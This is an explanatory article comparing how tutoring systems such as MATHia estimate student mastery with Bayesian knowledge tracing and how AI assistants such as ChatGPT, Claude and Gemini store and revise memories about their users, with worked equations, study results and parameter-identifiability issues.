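# What assistants that remember their users can learn from learner models in tutoring systems

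## What do a tutoring system and an assistant with memory each keep about a person?

A user model is the set of beliefs that a computer system stores about one user. A belief here is a number or a sentence that the software acts on and that may be wrong. Intelligent tutoring systems, which set exercises and adapt them to each student, have kept user models for some thirty years, and researchers call these learner models. General AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini started keeping user models much later. A persistent assistant is one that carries information about a user, mostly as text, from one conversation to later ones. A memory entry is one stored statement, for example that the user is vegetarian.

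Tutoring researchers have had decades to study how a system's estimates about students go wrong, how they become outdated, and what happens when students see and dispute them. Designers of assistants with memory now face many of the same problems, but they have much less to check their answers against.

### MATHia's learner model

MATHia is a mathematics program for grades 6 to 12 in American schools. It grew out of work at Carnegie Mellon University and was called Cognitive Tutor for many years. Its maker, Carnegie Learning, reports in its *Learner-Centered Exemplar* (2025) that over 700,000 students use it each year. The company recommends that students spend about 40% of their mathematics lessons in the software and the rest on group work in class.

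A MATHia course, such as Algebra I, is a fixed sequence of lessons called workspaces. Each workspace presents multi-step problems, and each step exercises a knowledge component, a small skill or fact that the software tracks separately. Levin, Baker and colleagues describe how students advance in *Evaluating Gaming Detector Model Robustness Over Time*. The software stores the probability that a student has mastered each component and updates it from the student's attempts using Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT). It treats a component as learned when the probability reaches the mastery threshold of 0.95. Students get more problems until they reach that threshold on every component, then move to the next workspace.

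Tracking steps helps a tutoring system locate the mistake behind a wrong answer. Carnegie Learning describes a student who multiplies ½ by ⅕ and gets 1. One way to get 1 is to rewrite the fractions as 5/10 and 2/10, multiply the numerators to get 10, and keep the denominator at 10, which is correct for addition. According to the company, three of the student's four steps were correct, and the student mixed up the procedures for addition and multiplication. MATHia can credit the correct steps and direct further practice at the faulty one, whereas software that recorded only final answers would have to lower its estimate of everything the student knows about fractions.

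Tutoring systems also infer things other than skill. When a wrong answer matches a known misconception, the system logs it as a "bug" and gives the student feedback written for that mistake. Systems can also infer when a student is gaming the system, which means getting answers accepted by exploiting hints and feedback instead of learning. For example, a student may ask for hint after hint until the last one gives the answer away, or type 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on until a number works. Researchers build detectors for this, which are classifiers that infer a behaviour or condition from a person's actions or words. The detectors that Levin and colleagues studied use measures such as the seconds spent on each action, recent requests for help, and the BKT estimate, so one uncertain inference serves as evidence for another.

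A live dashboard shows teachers which students are idle, which are making errors but progressing, and which probably will not progress without help. Another report predicts each student's end-of-course exam result from time spent, workspaces mastered, errors and hints. This information stays accurate for very different lengths of time. A student who has been idle for five minutes may be working a moment later, while a mastered skill should last the term.

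Students see the part of the model that covers their skills. A display called the skillometer shows a circle for each skill in the workspace, and the circle fills as the model's estimate of that skill rises.

### ChatGPT's memory

ChatGPT's memory has gone through three designs in little more than two years, according to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's announcement of the latest one. OpenAI launched the first, a list called saved memories, in April 2024. ChatGPT added entries only during a conversation and relied on strong cues to do so, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. It did not save most of what the user did not flag in this way. It also did not update the entries, so the trip was still listed as upcoming long after it had ended.

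In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it named dreaming, that creates memories from past conversations without the user asking. OpenAI also kept the saved list, because it judged that the first version of dreaming was never good enough to serve as the whole memory.

The rebuilt system of June 2026 is built on background synthesis. Paying users in the United States received it first, and a roughly fivefold cut in computing cost made it practical to offer to free users too. The system also revises entries as time passes, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes a statement that the user went there in July 2026. OpenAI reports that it recalls facts, follows preferences and accounts for the passage of time better than either earlier design.

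ChatGPT now draws on much more than chat. OpenAI's help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, lists past conversations, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. A memory summary page shows the highlights, but not everything the system can use. Where the option exists, users can switch back to the old list.

An entry on the 2024 list was typically something the user had asked ChatGPT to remember. Background synthesis instead draws entries from earlier conversations. OpenAI gives the example of a traveller whose past trip planning suggests that they like hotels with strong air conditioning and prefer quiet dinners to crowded bars. The traveller may have stated these preferences outright, or may only have asked for a cool room and a quiet table on one trip, in which case a language model has generalised from that trip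 to a lasting preference. Because its entries can now be inferences, ChatGPT has moved closer to MATHia, whose learner model consists entirely of inferences.

### Observe, write, retrieve, answer

The same loop runs under all these designs. Cheng, Ru and colleagues (2026), in *AMEMGYM*, a benchmark for assistant memory, write it in one line. At turn t the assistant receives an observation oₜ, which is what the user has just said, and holds a memory mₜ. From the two it produces an answer aₜ and a new memory:

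(oₜ, mₜ) → (aₜ, mₜ₊₁)

A memory usually holds far more than one answer needs, so it helps to split the line into three operations:

- retrieve: rₜ = R(oₜ, mₜ)
- answer: aₜ = A(oₜ, rₜ)
- write: mₜ₊₁ = W(mₜ, oₜ, aₜ)

In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks what to buy for automatic flash control with "my underwater photography setup". The user doesn't name the camera, but retrieval supplies it from earlier conversations, along with its housing and two models of flash. The assistant recommends a trigger that fits the housing and controls one of the flash models automatically. It advises setting the other by hand, since probably no single trigger works for both. The write step might then add that the user is shopping for a trigger.

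Each operation can fail separately, and Cheng and colleagues tell the failures apart by asking the assistant directly for the relevant facts about the user. If it gives them all correctly and its advice is still wrong, the fault lies in how it used them. If it gets some wrong, the researchers check what it answered at the nearest point where it should have stored them. A fact already missing then points to a failure of writing, while a fact present then but missing later points to a failure of reading.

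MATHia fits the scheme too. The observation is an attempt at a step, the memory is a table of probabilities that BKT updates, and the answer is feedback or another problem. Every step is already labeled with its knowledge component, so retrieval only requires looking up the matching probability, whereas an assistant has to search its memory.

*A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes user-centric memory, which holds lasting facts about a person such as goals, preferences and constraints, from agent-centric memory, which holds what the software has learned about doing its tasks. It also distinguishes whether memory of either kind is stored externally or in the model's own weights. Beliefs about users are easiest to inspect when they are stored externally as text, since a company can then display them and delete them one at a time.

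Claude's memory now takes that form. Anthropic extended memory to all Claude users in March 2026, according to Syracuse University, at first as a running summary of their conversations. The current design, introduced in Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, saves short files on separate topics during the conversation, and the user can read, edit or delete each file. Anthropic has moved from background synthesis to individual entries while OpenAI has moved in the opposite direction, which suggests that developers are far from settling on a form. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* also describes a separate search through old conversations for paying users. By default, Claude stores nothing on subjects such as health, religion or politics. Users can lift that restriction, but Claude still won't store a few kinds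 of information, such as immigration status.

When Gemini's memory is on, it generates "personalised insights" from past chats and may use sensitive information that the user gave in them, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). Google began extending this use of past chats to free users outside Europe in February 2026 (9to5Google, 2026). Users in eligible countries can also connect Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube, according to Google's *Personal Intelligence*. In November, Google added a page where users can inspect the resulting summary. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, describes entries sorted under background, relationships, work, interests and preferences, with a history of changes. Google officially limits the page to adult subscribers in the United States, but Keverenge found it working on a free account outside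 the country.

### What a tutor has that an assistant lacks

Tutoring systems and assistants with memory both have to represent a belief about a person, update it as evidence comes in and time passes, show it to that person, and correct it when it is wrong.

| Task | MATHia | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Represent | A probability for each knowledge component | Statements in ordinary language |
| Update | BKT, from attempts at problem steps | Background synthesis, from chats and other sources |
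| Show | Skillometer | Memory summary, and a list of sources under some answers |
| Correct | The student solves more problems | The user edits or deletes an entry, or states the correction in a chat |

The last row shows the widest gap. A student who thinks the estimate is too low has to prove it by getting steps right, while a ChatGPT user can object in a sentence. The gap exists because MATHia has an answer key. It can mark a step right or wrong as soon as the student enters it, and its developers can test the learner model against what students do next. If students keep failing steps that the model rates as mastered, the data will show that something in the model is wrong. ChatGPT has no answer key for the entry about quiet dinners, and the user's choices may not show whether the entry is right. A user who accepts the recommended restaurant may simply not care much, and one who rejects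 it may dislike the menu.

Scoring what an assistant remembers requires a record of the truth about its users, and no company has such a record for its real customers. Cheng and colleagues therefore simulated the users. They drew profiles from a pool of 100,000 personas and fixed in advance the important facts about each user, along with the life events that would change them. A language model then played the user in conversation, and the researchers could compare what the assistant remembered with what they had written down.

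Even in mathematics, an answer key only establishes whether an answer is correct. The tutor has to estimate mastery, which nobody observes directly, so designers still have to decide what an answer is evidence of. In 2005, Cognitive Tutor counted a request for a hint on the first attempt at a step as an error and lowered its estimate of the skill. By 2021, MATHia did so only for the final hint, which contains the answer, and a correct attempt after the first hint raised the estimate as much as an unaided one. The same behaviour, asking for one hint and then answering correctly, therefore lowered the estimate under the 2005 rule and raised it under the 2021 rule.

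There is no answer key for whether a student is gaming the system. Levin and colleagues had people read short stretches of the log and judge each one. On a trial set of 60, two coders reached a kappa of 0.62, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Researchers often accept 0.6 for behaviour this hard to define. Without a key to check them against, a tutor's beliefs about a student's conduct are more like an assistant's beliefs about its user than like the tutor's beliefs about the student's skill with fractions.

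A tutor's subject is also bounded. One MATHia workspace, on equivalent ratios, tracks five skills, which its designers listed before any student logged in. An assistant's user may bring up a tax return and a sick parent on the same day. No one has listed in advance what is worth remembering about that user, so the software has to choose what to store as well as what to conclude. If it passes over a fact, there is no blank field to show that something is missing. Cheng and colleagues had to supply both the answer key and a limit on what there was to know about their simulated users. They made every fact a variable with a fixed set of possible values.

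A tutoring system's purpose comes from the curriculum. An estimate of 0.6 means more practice and an estimate of 0.95 means moving on, whether or not the student cares about ratios. The course is meant to raise these estimates, so change in the student also has an intended direction. OpenAI wants ChatGPT's memory to carry useful context forward, follow preferences and stay current. These aims describe a good record but don't specify what the user is trying to achieve, which may differ from one conversation to the next. An accurate entry can therefore help in one conversation and intrude in another. A user's need for strong air conditioning is relevant to a search for their own hotel but not to a colleague's itinerary. OpenAI gives users a control labelled "Don't mention this again", which they may well want to use on accurate entries. Such a control would be of little use in MATHia, because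 the student does not decide whether a weak skill comes up again.

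## How does a tutor turn answers into a belief about what a student knows?

Albert Corbett and John Anderson of Carnegie Mellon University developed Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT), the method behind MATHia's estimates, for the ACT Programming Tutor, which taught languages such as Lisp. They adapted a procedure that Richard Atkinson had described in 1972, and set out their method in full in 1994. BKT remains one of the most widely studied and applied ways of modelling students, according to *StanBKT* (2026), which proposes a new way to estimate its parameters.

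The programming tutor contained several hundred if-then rules for writing programs, and each rule was a knowledge component. *Modeling Student Knowledge* (Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto, 2000) gives an equivalent rule from algebra: if the goal is to solve for X and the equation has the form aX = b, then divide both sides by a. The programming tutor could solve every exercise with its rules. When a student entered a step, the tutor looked for a rule that would have produced it. If it found one, it accepted the step as a correct use of that rule; otherwise, it flagged an error and let the student try again.

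Normally only the first attempt at a step changes the estimate. *Knowledge Inference*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Pennsylvania, notes that later attempts carry some information but the first gives the clearest evidence. By the second attempt, the student already knows that the first was wrong. Most systems also score a request for help as a wrong answer, according to *KT Learning Lab 1*, a teaching page on the method, although MATHia's current rule is more lenient.

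### Four parameters and two steps

BKT treats a skill as something the student either knows or doesn't know. Nobody can observe which, so the software keeps a probability, and four parameters govern how that probability moves:

- **L₀, prior knowledge:** the probability that the student knows the skill before first using it in the software, for example from reading the textbook.
- **T, learning:** the probability that a student who doesn't know the skill learns it at any one opportunity to use it.
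- **G, guess:** the probability that a student who doesn't know the skill answers correctly anyway.
- **S, slip:** the probability that a student who knows the skill answers wrongly anyway.

Call the current probability L. Before the student answers, the software can already predict the result. A right answer can come from a student who knows the skill and doesn't slip, or from one who doesn't know it and guesses well:

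P(right) = L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G

Once the answer is in, Bayes' theorem gives the probability K that the student knew the skill when answering. After a right answer, K is the share of the predicted right answers that would come from students who know the skill:

K = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]

After a wrong answer, K is the corresponding share of wrong answers:

K = LS / [LS + (1 − L)(1 − G)]

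The second step allows for learning. The student has just practised the skill and received feedback, so a student who didn't know it a moment ago may know it now. The software adds that chance, and the result becomes L for the next answer:

new L = K + (1 − K)T

A mistake is evidence that the student lacked the skill, but BKT's learning step uses the same probability of learning after a mistake as after a correct answer.

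Developers estimate the four values for each skill from the logs of earlier students, choosing those that best predict the recorded answers. *pyBKT* (Badrinath, Wang and Pardos, 2021) describes free software for this. The software starts with provisional values, estimates how likely each student was to know the skill at each point, re-estimates the values from those probabilities, and repeats. The paper reports a prior of 0.17, a learning rate of 0.13 and a guess rate of 0.26 for a skill called "Polynomial Factors" in logs from ASSISTments, an online mathematics platform. Sometimes several sets of values fit the same answers equally well.

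### Five answers, worked through

Suppose a skill has L₀ = 0.3, T = 0.1, G = 0.2 and S = 0.1, and a student answers right, right, wrong, right, right.

Before the first answer, the predicted chance of success is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41. The student answers correctly, so K = 0.27 / 0.41 = 0.66. The learning step adds a tenth of the remaining 0.34, which brings L to 0.69. The other answers follow in the same way:

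| Answer | L before | Predicted chance of a right answer | K, after the evidence | L, after the learning step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Right | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| 2. Right | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 3. Wrong | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| 4. Right | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 5. Right | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

L passes the mastery threshold of 0.95 only at the fifth answer. A third right answer in a row would have raised L to 0.98, so the mistake meant the student had to answer two more questions.

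An example with 1,000 students shows why a single mistake lowers the estimate so far, from 0.92 to 0.63. If all of them have reached 0.92, about 919 know the skill and 81 don't. One in ten of those who know it will slip, which makes 92 wrong answers. Eight in ten of those who don't know it will fail to guess the right answer, which makes 65. So only 92 of the 157 students who answer wrongly know the skill, or 59%. The learning step then raises the estimate to 63%.

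The arithmetic is simpler in odds, the probability that the student knows the skill divided by the probability that the student doesn't. A right answer multiplies the odds by (1 − S)/G, which is 4.5 here. A wrong answer multiplies them by S/(1 − G), which is one eighth. One mistake therefore outweighs one success. The next table starts from the same 0.92 and shows what a single wrong answer does under other values of G and S, with T still at 0.1:

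| S | G | Right answer multiplies the odds by | Wrong answer multiplies the odds by | L after one wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 4.75 | 0.06 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.73 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 0.38 | 0.83 |

The slip rate mostly determines how much a wrong answer lowers the tutor's belief that a student knows the skill. If students who know the skill rarely slip, a wrong answer is strong evidence that this student doesn't know it. The guess rate mostly determines how much a right answer raises that belief. On true-or-false questions, where G is about 0.5, a right answer less than doubles the odds that the student knows the skill.

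The order of the answers also affects L. If the same student had made the mistake first and then answered correctly four times, L would have gone to 0.15, 0.49, 0.83, 0.96 and 0.99, and passed the threshold one question sooner. An early mistake lowers the final value of L less because the student has had more chances to learn since making it.

Some parameter values make the estimate move in the wrong direction. *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model* (van de Sande, 2013) shows that a long run of right answers moves the estimate toward 1, and a long run of wrong answers moves it toward (1 − G)T / (1 − G − S), which is 0.11 in the example. This limit is above 0 because the learning step adds a little after every mistake. If a student's L is below 0.11, a wrong answer raises it. If G and S add up to more than 1, students who don't know the skill are more likely to answer correctly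 than students who do, and right answers lower the estimate. Developers avoid this by capping G and S. The Pennsylvania slides attribute caps of 0.3 for G and 0.1 for S to Corbett and Anderson, and looser caps of 0.5 for both to later work.

### What the method assumes

BKT treats a skill as either known or not known. An estimate of 0.6 therefore means there is a 60% chance that the student knows the skill, not that the student knows 60% of it, although a partly filled circle on a skillometer is easy to misread that way. The original model also assumes that students never forget a skill they have learned.

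Another assumption is that skills are independent. Practice on one rule doesn't change the estimate for any other, and the chance of completing a whole exercise is the product of the chances for its steps. One exercise in the programming tutor asks the student to write a function that replaces the first element of a list, which takes eight steps. If each step has a 0.95 chance of success, the chance of completing the exercise is 0.66.

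The designers also have to divide the subject into the right skills. Corbett and colleagues found a mistake of this kind in an algebra lesson about objects thrown into the air. Students had to substitute a time into a quadratic expression to find the height, and most problems asked for this twice. Errors fell on the second question, where students could repeat what they had just done, and rose again on the first question of the next problem. When both questions were counted as one skill, the estimate of T was 0.44. Separating them gave 0.22 for recalling the method afresh and 0.94 for repeating it. Combining them had doubled the apparent rate of learning, so the software would have credited students with mastery too early.

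The answers must also be the student's own. In the high schools that used the algebra tutor, students at neighbouring computers helped each other. The researchers thought this could be good for learning but recognised that it made the estimates less valid.

Finally, standard BKT gives every student the same four values for a given skill. A student who picks up new rules at once and one who needs ten tries start from the same L₀ and have the same T. This assumption caused problems in Corbett and Anderson's first tests of the method.

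### Predictions against test scores

Mastery cannot be observed directly, so Corbett and Anderson tested the predictions that follow from it, first on steps inside the tutor and then on tests that students took without its help. In an early check, students had scored higher on tests when the software used knowledge tracing to assign extra exercises.

*Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor* (Corbett and Anderson, 1992) describes two problems found in a closer assessment. The first was that the software had used the same four values for every rule. Across 158 steps, the predicted and actual rates of right answers had a correlation of only 0.47, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Letting the values differ between rules raised it to 0.85, though only in a fit made after the fact. The second problem, which was harder to explain away, was that students who had needed more exercises to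 reach mastery did worse on the test, with a correlation of −0.52. If all of them had really mastered the rules, the number of exercises they needed should not have predicted their scores.

Corbett and Anderson then ran a new study with separate values for each of 35 rules. Twenty-five students completed 40 required exercises and an average of 23 extra ones. Predictions of performance inside the tutor improved, to a correlation of 0.71, but students who needed more exercises still tended to do worse on the test, with a correlation of −0.44.

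One possible explanation is that all students shared the same parameters. When the researchers fitted the model separately to students with high and low test scores, the average L₀ was 0.63 for the high scorers and 0.49 for the low scorers. A single value for everyone is too low for fast learners, who then practise more than they need, and too high for slow learners, whose estimates reach 0.95 before they have learned the rule.

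Corbett, Anderson and colleagues (1994), in *Individual Differences and Predictive Validity in Student Modeling*, therefore gave each student four weights, one for each kind of parameter. The software converts a parameter p to odds, multiplies the odds by the student's weight w, and converts the result back:

p′ = pw / (1 − p + pw)

For a student with a learning weight of 2, a T of 0.1 becomes 0.18. One student doesn't produce enough answers to fit separate values for every rule, so the researchers estimated each student's four weights from that student's total errors on the required exercises.

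Twenty college students tried this version. The second of their three tests mattered most because it followed four sections in which everyone had practised to a probability of 0.95. The model predicted that students would complete 87% of that test's exercises correctly, but they completed 76%. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.31 with individual scores, an improvement on the unweighted model, which could not distinguish such students at all. However, the students' raw error rates in the tutor had a correlation of −0.63 with the same scores, so counting mistakes ranked the students better than the model did.

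In their 2000 paper, Corbett and colleagues report the last study in Corbett and Anderson's series. Twenty-five students worked through five sections of the Lisp course to mastery and took three tests. The table shows the proportion of test exercises that they completed correctly, the proportion that the model predicted, and the correlation between the two across students:

| Test | Actual | Predicted | Correlation |
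|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.66 |

The model's predictions were close to the class averages but too high every time. It distinguished well between individual students only on the third test. The first test was so easy that there was little difference between students to predict.

Practice guided by the model did help. Of these students, 56% got at least 90% of the test right, compared with 24% of a second group of 21 who did only the required problems. The second group did 38 problems per student, while the first averaged 67. The comparison therefore supports extra practice chosen with BKT, but it gives little evidence about whether 0.95 was an accurate probability.

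In follow-up studies, researchers concluded that the predictions were too high because some students had learned rules that worked only inside the tutor. A student could, for example, pick whichever Lisp operator the skill meter had not yet ticked off. The model tended to overestimate students more when they knew fewer of the underlying facts about Lisp, with a correlation of −0.63 between factual knowledge and the size of the overestimate. Students who fell furthest short of their predicted scores had spent longer on the tests, which counts against low effort as the cause. Forgetting also seemed an unlikely cause, because the time since students had studied a section made no difference to the size of the error.

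The researchers therefore gave 21 students extra feedback about those facts during practice, while 18 used the ordinary tutor. Both groups worked until they had reached 0.95 on every rule in the learner model, and both needed about 39 problems, but they had not learned the same thing. On the test, the group with extra feedback averaged 96% and the other group 86%. In the extra-feedback group, 90% of students scored 90% or more, compared with 50% in the other group.

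### Fitting the model to a student or a question

Later researchers built such differences into the model. *Individualized Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Models* (Yudelson, Koedinger and Gordon, 2013) found that predictions were better with a separate learning rate for each student than with a separate prior, according to a survey of variants by Badrinath and colleagues. One likely reason is that the prior, L₀, enters the calculation only once, while the learning rate, T, enters after every answer.

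Questions that test the same skill can differ in how often students guess or slip. A question with four options is easier to guess than one where the student types a number, and a badly worded question causes more slips. Pardos and Heffernan's *KT-IDEM* extends the model to account for item difficulty by giving each item its own G and S. A right answer to a hard question then raises the estimate more than a right answer to an easy one. Baker and colleagues used the circumstances of each answer to estimate whether it was a guess or a slip. Other variants let the learning rate depend on the item, the order in which students see the items, or the kind of teaching they have just received.

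All of these additions need data. A developer can estimate an item's guess rate from the answers of the many students who have attempted it, but a student's learning rate has to come from that student's own answers. There are few of those at the start, when the estimate would be most useful.

### What could stand in for a marked answer?

ChatGPT's entry about a traveller who prefers quiet dinners reads the same whether it is based on one remark or twenty, so the assistant has no equivalent of the difference between 0.63 and 0.98 to act on. The entry also doesn't determine how much the belief should weaken if the traveller books a table at a noisy bar. In BKT, the values of G and S fix the size of that change before the evidence arrives. With a written entry, a language model has to judge the size of the change each time it revises the memory.

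BKT also makes predictions that can be tested. Before the third answer in the worked example, it estimated an 84% chance of success, and the student failed. One failure proves little, but developers can collect thousands of predictions near 84% and check whether about 84% of those answers were right. "Prefers quiet dinners" doesn't specify what the traveller will do or how often, so it is hard to say what would be evidence against it.

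A developer could ask the language model to attach a probability to each entry, but those probabilities may be unreliable. *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (2025) argues that language models can to some extent estimate whether a student will succeed at the next task, but don't produce stable probabilities of mastery across skills as the answers accumulate, even after further training. Newer models may be steadier, but a stated probability of 80% still means little until someone has compared such estimates with actual outcomes. Tutoring itself has been moving away from explicit estimates. *DeepTutor* (2026) observes that tutors built on language models cover more subjects and converse more freely, but often put less emphasis on a learner model that people can inspect.

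Some researchers are trying to extract graded answers from conversation. In one approach, a language model reads a dialogue between tutor and student, identifies the skill involved in each turn, and judges whether the student got it right. Knowledge tracing can then run on those labels. According to *StudentSim* (2026), this approach predicts students' answers better than classical methods, especially when data are limited. *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues* (2026) adds an estimate of how hard the tutor's next question is, and predicts whether the student will answer it correctly. These methods show that conversation can supply the evidence that would otherwise come from a form. But they still rely on a tutor who asks questions with right answers, and assistants don't usually test their users.

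However, BKT never observes mastery either. It needs a recurring event that is more likely if the belief is true than if it is false. For an assistant, a user's choices might be such events. In an invented example, travellers who prefer quiet dinners pick the quiet restaurant 80% of the time, and travellers with no preference pick it half the time. Each quiet choice then multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, compared with 4.5 for a right answer in the worked example. Leaving the learning step aside, two right answers raise a belief from 0.5 to 0.95. The restaurant belief would need seven quiet choices in a row, and few people ask an assistant for a restaurant that often.

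Nobody has real values for these rates for assistants. Tutoring developers can estimate G and S because thousands of students attempt the same kinds of step, but two restaurant choices are rarely alike. A company with many users could still estimate rates for broad kinds of choice, and could test them by recording what an entry predicts before the user chooses and comparing that with the choice.

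Asking the user directly would give stronger evidence than observing their choices. Few people who like noisy bars will say they prefer quiet restaurants, so one answer could be worth many observations. But questions take up the user's time, so an assistant would have to save them for entries that affect its advice. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) similarly judges a tutor's estimate by whether it changes what the tutor does.

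Anyone who uses choices as evidence also has to account for the assistant's influence on them. In a tutoring system, a hint that contains the answer makes the student's next response almost no evidence of skill. An assistant can cause the same problem by acting on the entry about quiet dinners. If it recommends only quiet restaurants, the traveller will probably book one whether or not the entry is true, so the booking should not change the odds that the entry is true.

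## When does a good prediction show that the belief is true?

Developers can check BKT's predictions against students' answers, but they have no such check on L, the estimate used to decide when practice ends. Accurate predictions don't confirm L, because a wrong belief about a student's knowledge can still produce them.

### Two sets of parameters, one curve

Beck and Chang (2007) showed in *Identifiability* that very different parameters can fit the same performance equally well. Their argument is about the average performance curve, which gives the share of students who answer correctly on each successive try at a skill.

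BKT's four parameters determine this curve. At each try, a student who doesn't know the skill has a chance T of learning it. By try n there have been n − 1 such chances, so the share of students who still don't know the skill is:

U = (1 − L₀)(1 − T)ⁿ⁻¹

These students answer correctly with probability G, and all the others with probability 1 − S. Adding the two groups gives:

P(right at try n) = (1 − U)(1 − S) + UG = (1 − S) − (1 − S − G)(1 − L₀)(1 − T)ⁿ⁻¹

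The curve rises toward 1 − S, and the remaining gap shrinks by a fraction T at each try. For a given S, the guess rate G and prior knowledge L₀ affect the curve only through the product (1 − S − G)(1 − L₀), which is the gap at the first try. A higher guess rate with lower prior knowledge can therefore produce the same curve. As van de Sande pointed out, the curve has only three free parameters, although the model has four.

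The table compares two sets of values, both with S = 0.05 and T = 0.1:

| | Low guess rate | High guess rate |
|---|---|---|
| G | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| L₀ | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Gap at the first try | 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42 | 0.50 × 0.84 = 0.42 |
| Share answering correctly, first try | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Share answering correctly, fifth try | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Share who know the skill at the fifth try | 0.61 | 0.45 |
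| Tries before 95% know the skill | 24 | 27 |

Beck and Chang's own examples are further apart. One has L₀ = 0.56 and no guessing. Another has L₀ = 0.01 and G = 0.53, similar to the values used in the Reading Tutor, a program that listened to children read aloud. Its speech recogniser often accepted misread words. In the paper, mastery comes at 24 tries with the first set and 32 with the second. The formula above gives 22 and 30, but the two sets still differ by eight tries in how much practice a student needs.

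### What the full record adds

An average curve doesn't show which student gave which answers. In *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, Doroudi and Brunskill (2017) argued that Beck and Chang had therefore not found an identifiability problem in the strict sense. A model is identifiable if no two sets of parameters give the same probability to every possible set of observations. BKT is a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state changes from step to step and produces the observations. Using an existing theorem about such models, Doroudi and Brunskill proved that BKT is identifiable under mild conditions on its parameters. Some condition is necessary because, if students who don't know the skill answered correctly as often as those who do, no one could tell from the answers who knows it.

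The two columns of the table show how full records help. A student who knows the skill from the start answers the first two questions correctly with probability 0.95², or 0.90. A student who doesn't know it must guess the first answer correctly, then either learn the skill and answer the second question without slipping, or guess correctly again. The probability of this is 0.08 with the low guess rate and 0.225 with the high one. Out of 1,000 students, about 409 would get both questions right with the low guess rate and 333 with the high one, although the number who get each individual question right would be the same at both rates.

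The proof assumes unlimited data from students who learn as BKT describes. Actual logs are finite, and *StanBKT* still warns that several sets of parameter values may fit the same data equally well. Doroudi and Brunskill also examined what happens when the assumption about learning is wrong, by fitting BKT to data generated by other models of learning. They found that the best-fitting parameters could contradict their own definitions, a problem they call semantic model degeneracy.

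Suppose students improve gradually and the log ends when they are getting about half their answers right. BKT has only two levels, knowing and not knowing, so the fitting software may place the upper level near 50%, which would give students who supposedly know the skill a slip rate of about 0.5. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the best two-level approximation to gradual improvement.

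### Ruling out impossible values

Caps on G and S usually prevent the clearest degenerate case, in which a student who knows the skill is more likely to fail than one who doesn't. Shchepakin, Sankaranarayanan and Zimmaro, in *Parametric Constraints for Bayesian Knowledge Tracing from First Principles* (2024), derived bounds instead. They required that a right answer never lower the estimate and that a wrong answer never raise it, even after the learning step. The bounds that follow are:

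G + S ≤ 1 and L₀ > (1 − G)T / (1 − S − G)

The Reading Tutor values in Beck and Chang's example violate the second bound, since L₀ is 0.01 and the minimum is 0.11. With these values, a wrong answer would raise the estimate from 0.01 to 0.10. That increase may still be correct for a lesson on something entirely new, where nobody knows the skill beforehand and one student in ten learns it from the feedback on a mistake. Both columns of the table satisfy the bounds, so we can't use the bounds to tell which column is right.

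Beck and Chang's own remedy was to start the fitting with assumptions about which values were plausible. For L₀, they added the equivalent of nine imaginary cases of a student knowing a word at the start and six of a student not knowing it. These imaginary cases count for less as real data accumulate. They tested the method on Reading Tutor logs from 360 children, treating each of 3,532 English words as a separate skill.

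The priors improved prediction only slightly. The usual measure is AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher predicted probability to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For children whose data had not been used in fitting, the AUC was 0.620 with the priors and 0.614 without. The two versions differed much more in how many tries they implied children needed to master a word. For "bought", "Rome" and "twist", the version with priors implied 24, 16 and 15 tries, while the version without them implied 302, 5,306 and 22,313. A model could therefore be very wrong about how children learn and still predict their answers almost as well as one with more realistic beliefs.

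Beck and Chang also compared L₀ with how common each word is in English, since children should already know more of the common words. Word frequency accounted for 16% of the variation in L₀ with the priors and 1% without them. Neither version used word frequency, so this comparison could test the estimates of prior knowledge, which the children's answers could not do.

Baker, Corbett and Aleven (2008) instead let the chance of a guess or slip depend on the circumstances of each answer. They first estimated how likely an answer was to be a guess, using the student's next two answers on the same skill. With the parameters of the earlier worked example and an estimate of 0.5, a right answer has an 18% chance of being a guess. That chance rises to 92% if the next two answers are wrong and falls to 3% if both are right. Future answers aren't available during a lesson, so the researchers trained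 a model to estimate the same probability from data already in the log, such as how quickly the student answered and how much help they had requested. The training labels still depend on BKT's assumptions about learning, so errors in those assumptions can lead to errors in the model's estimates.

### More accurate models

Several rival methods make no claim about whether a student knows a skill. Performance factors analysis (PFA) counts a student's earlier right answers, s, and wrong answers, f, and predicts the probability p of success on the next question:

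ln(p / (1 − p)) = β + γs + ρf

Here β reflects how easy the skill is, γ is the effect of each earlier right answer, and ρ is the effect of each earlier wrong answer. Unlike in BKT, the order of the answers doesn't affect the prediction.

Deep knowledge tracing (DKT), introduced in 2015, uses a recurrent neural network that updates a long list of numbers after each answer and estimates the student's chance of success on every skill. Attention models such as SAKT calculate how much weight to give each earlier answer when predicting the next one. Both kinds of network can use answers on one skill to predict answers on another, which standard BKT can't do.

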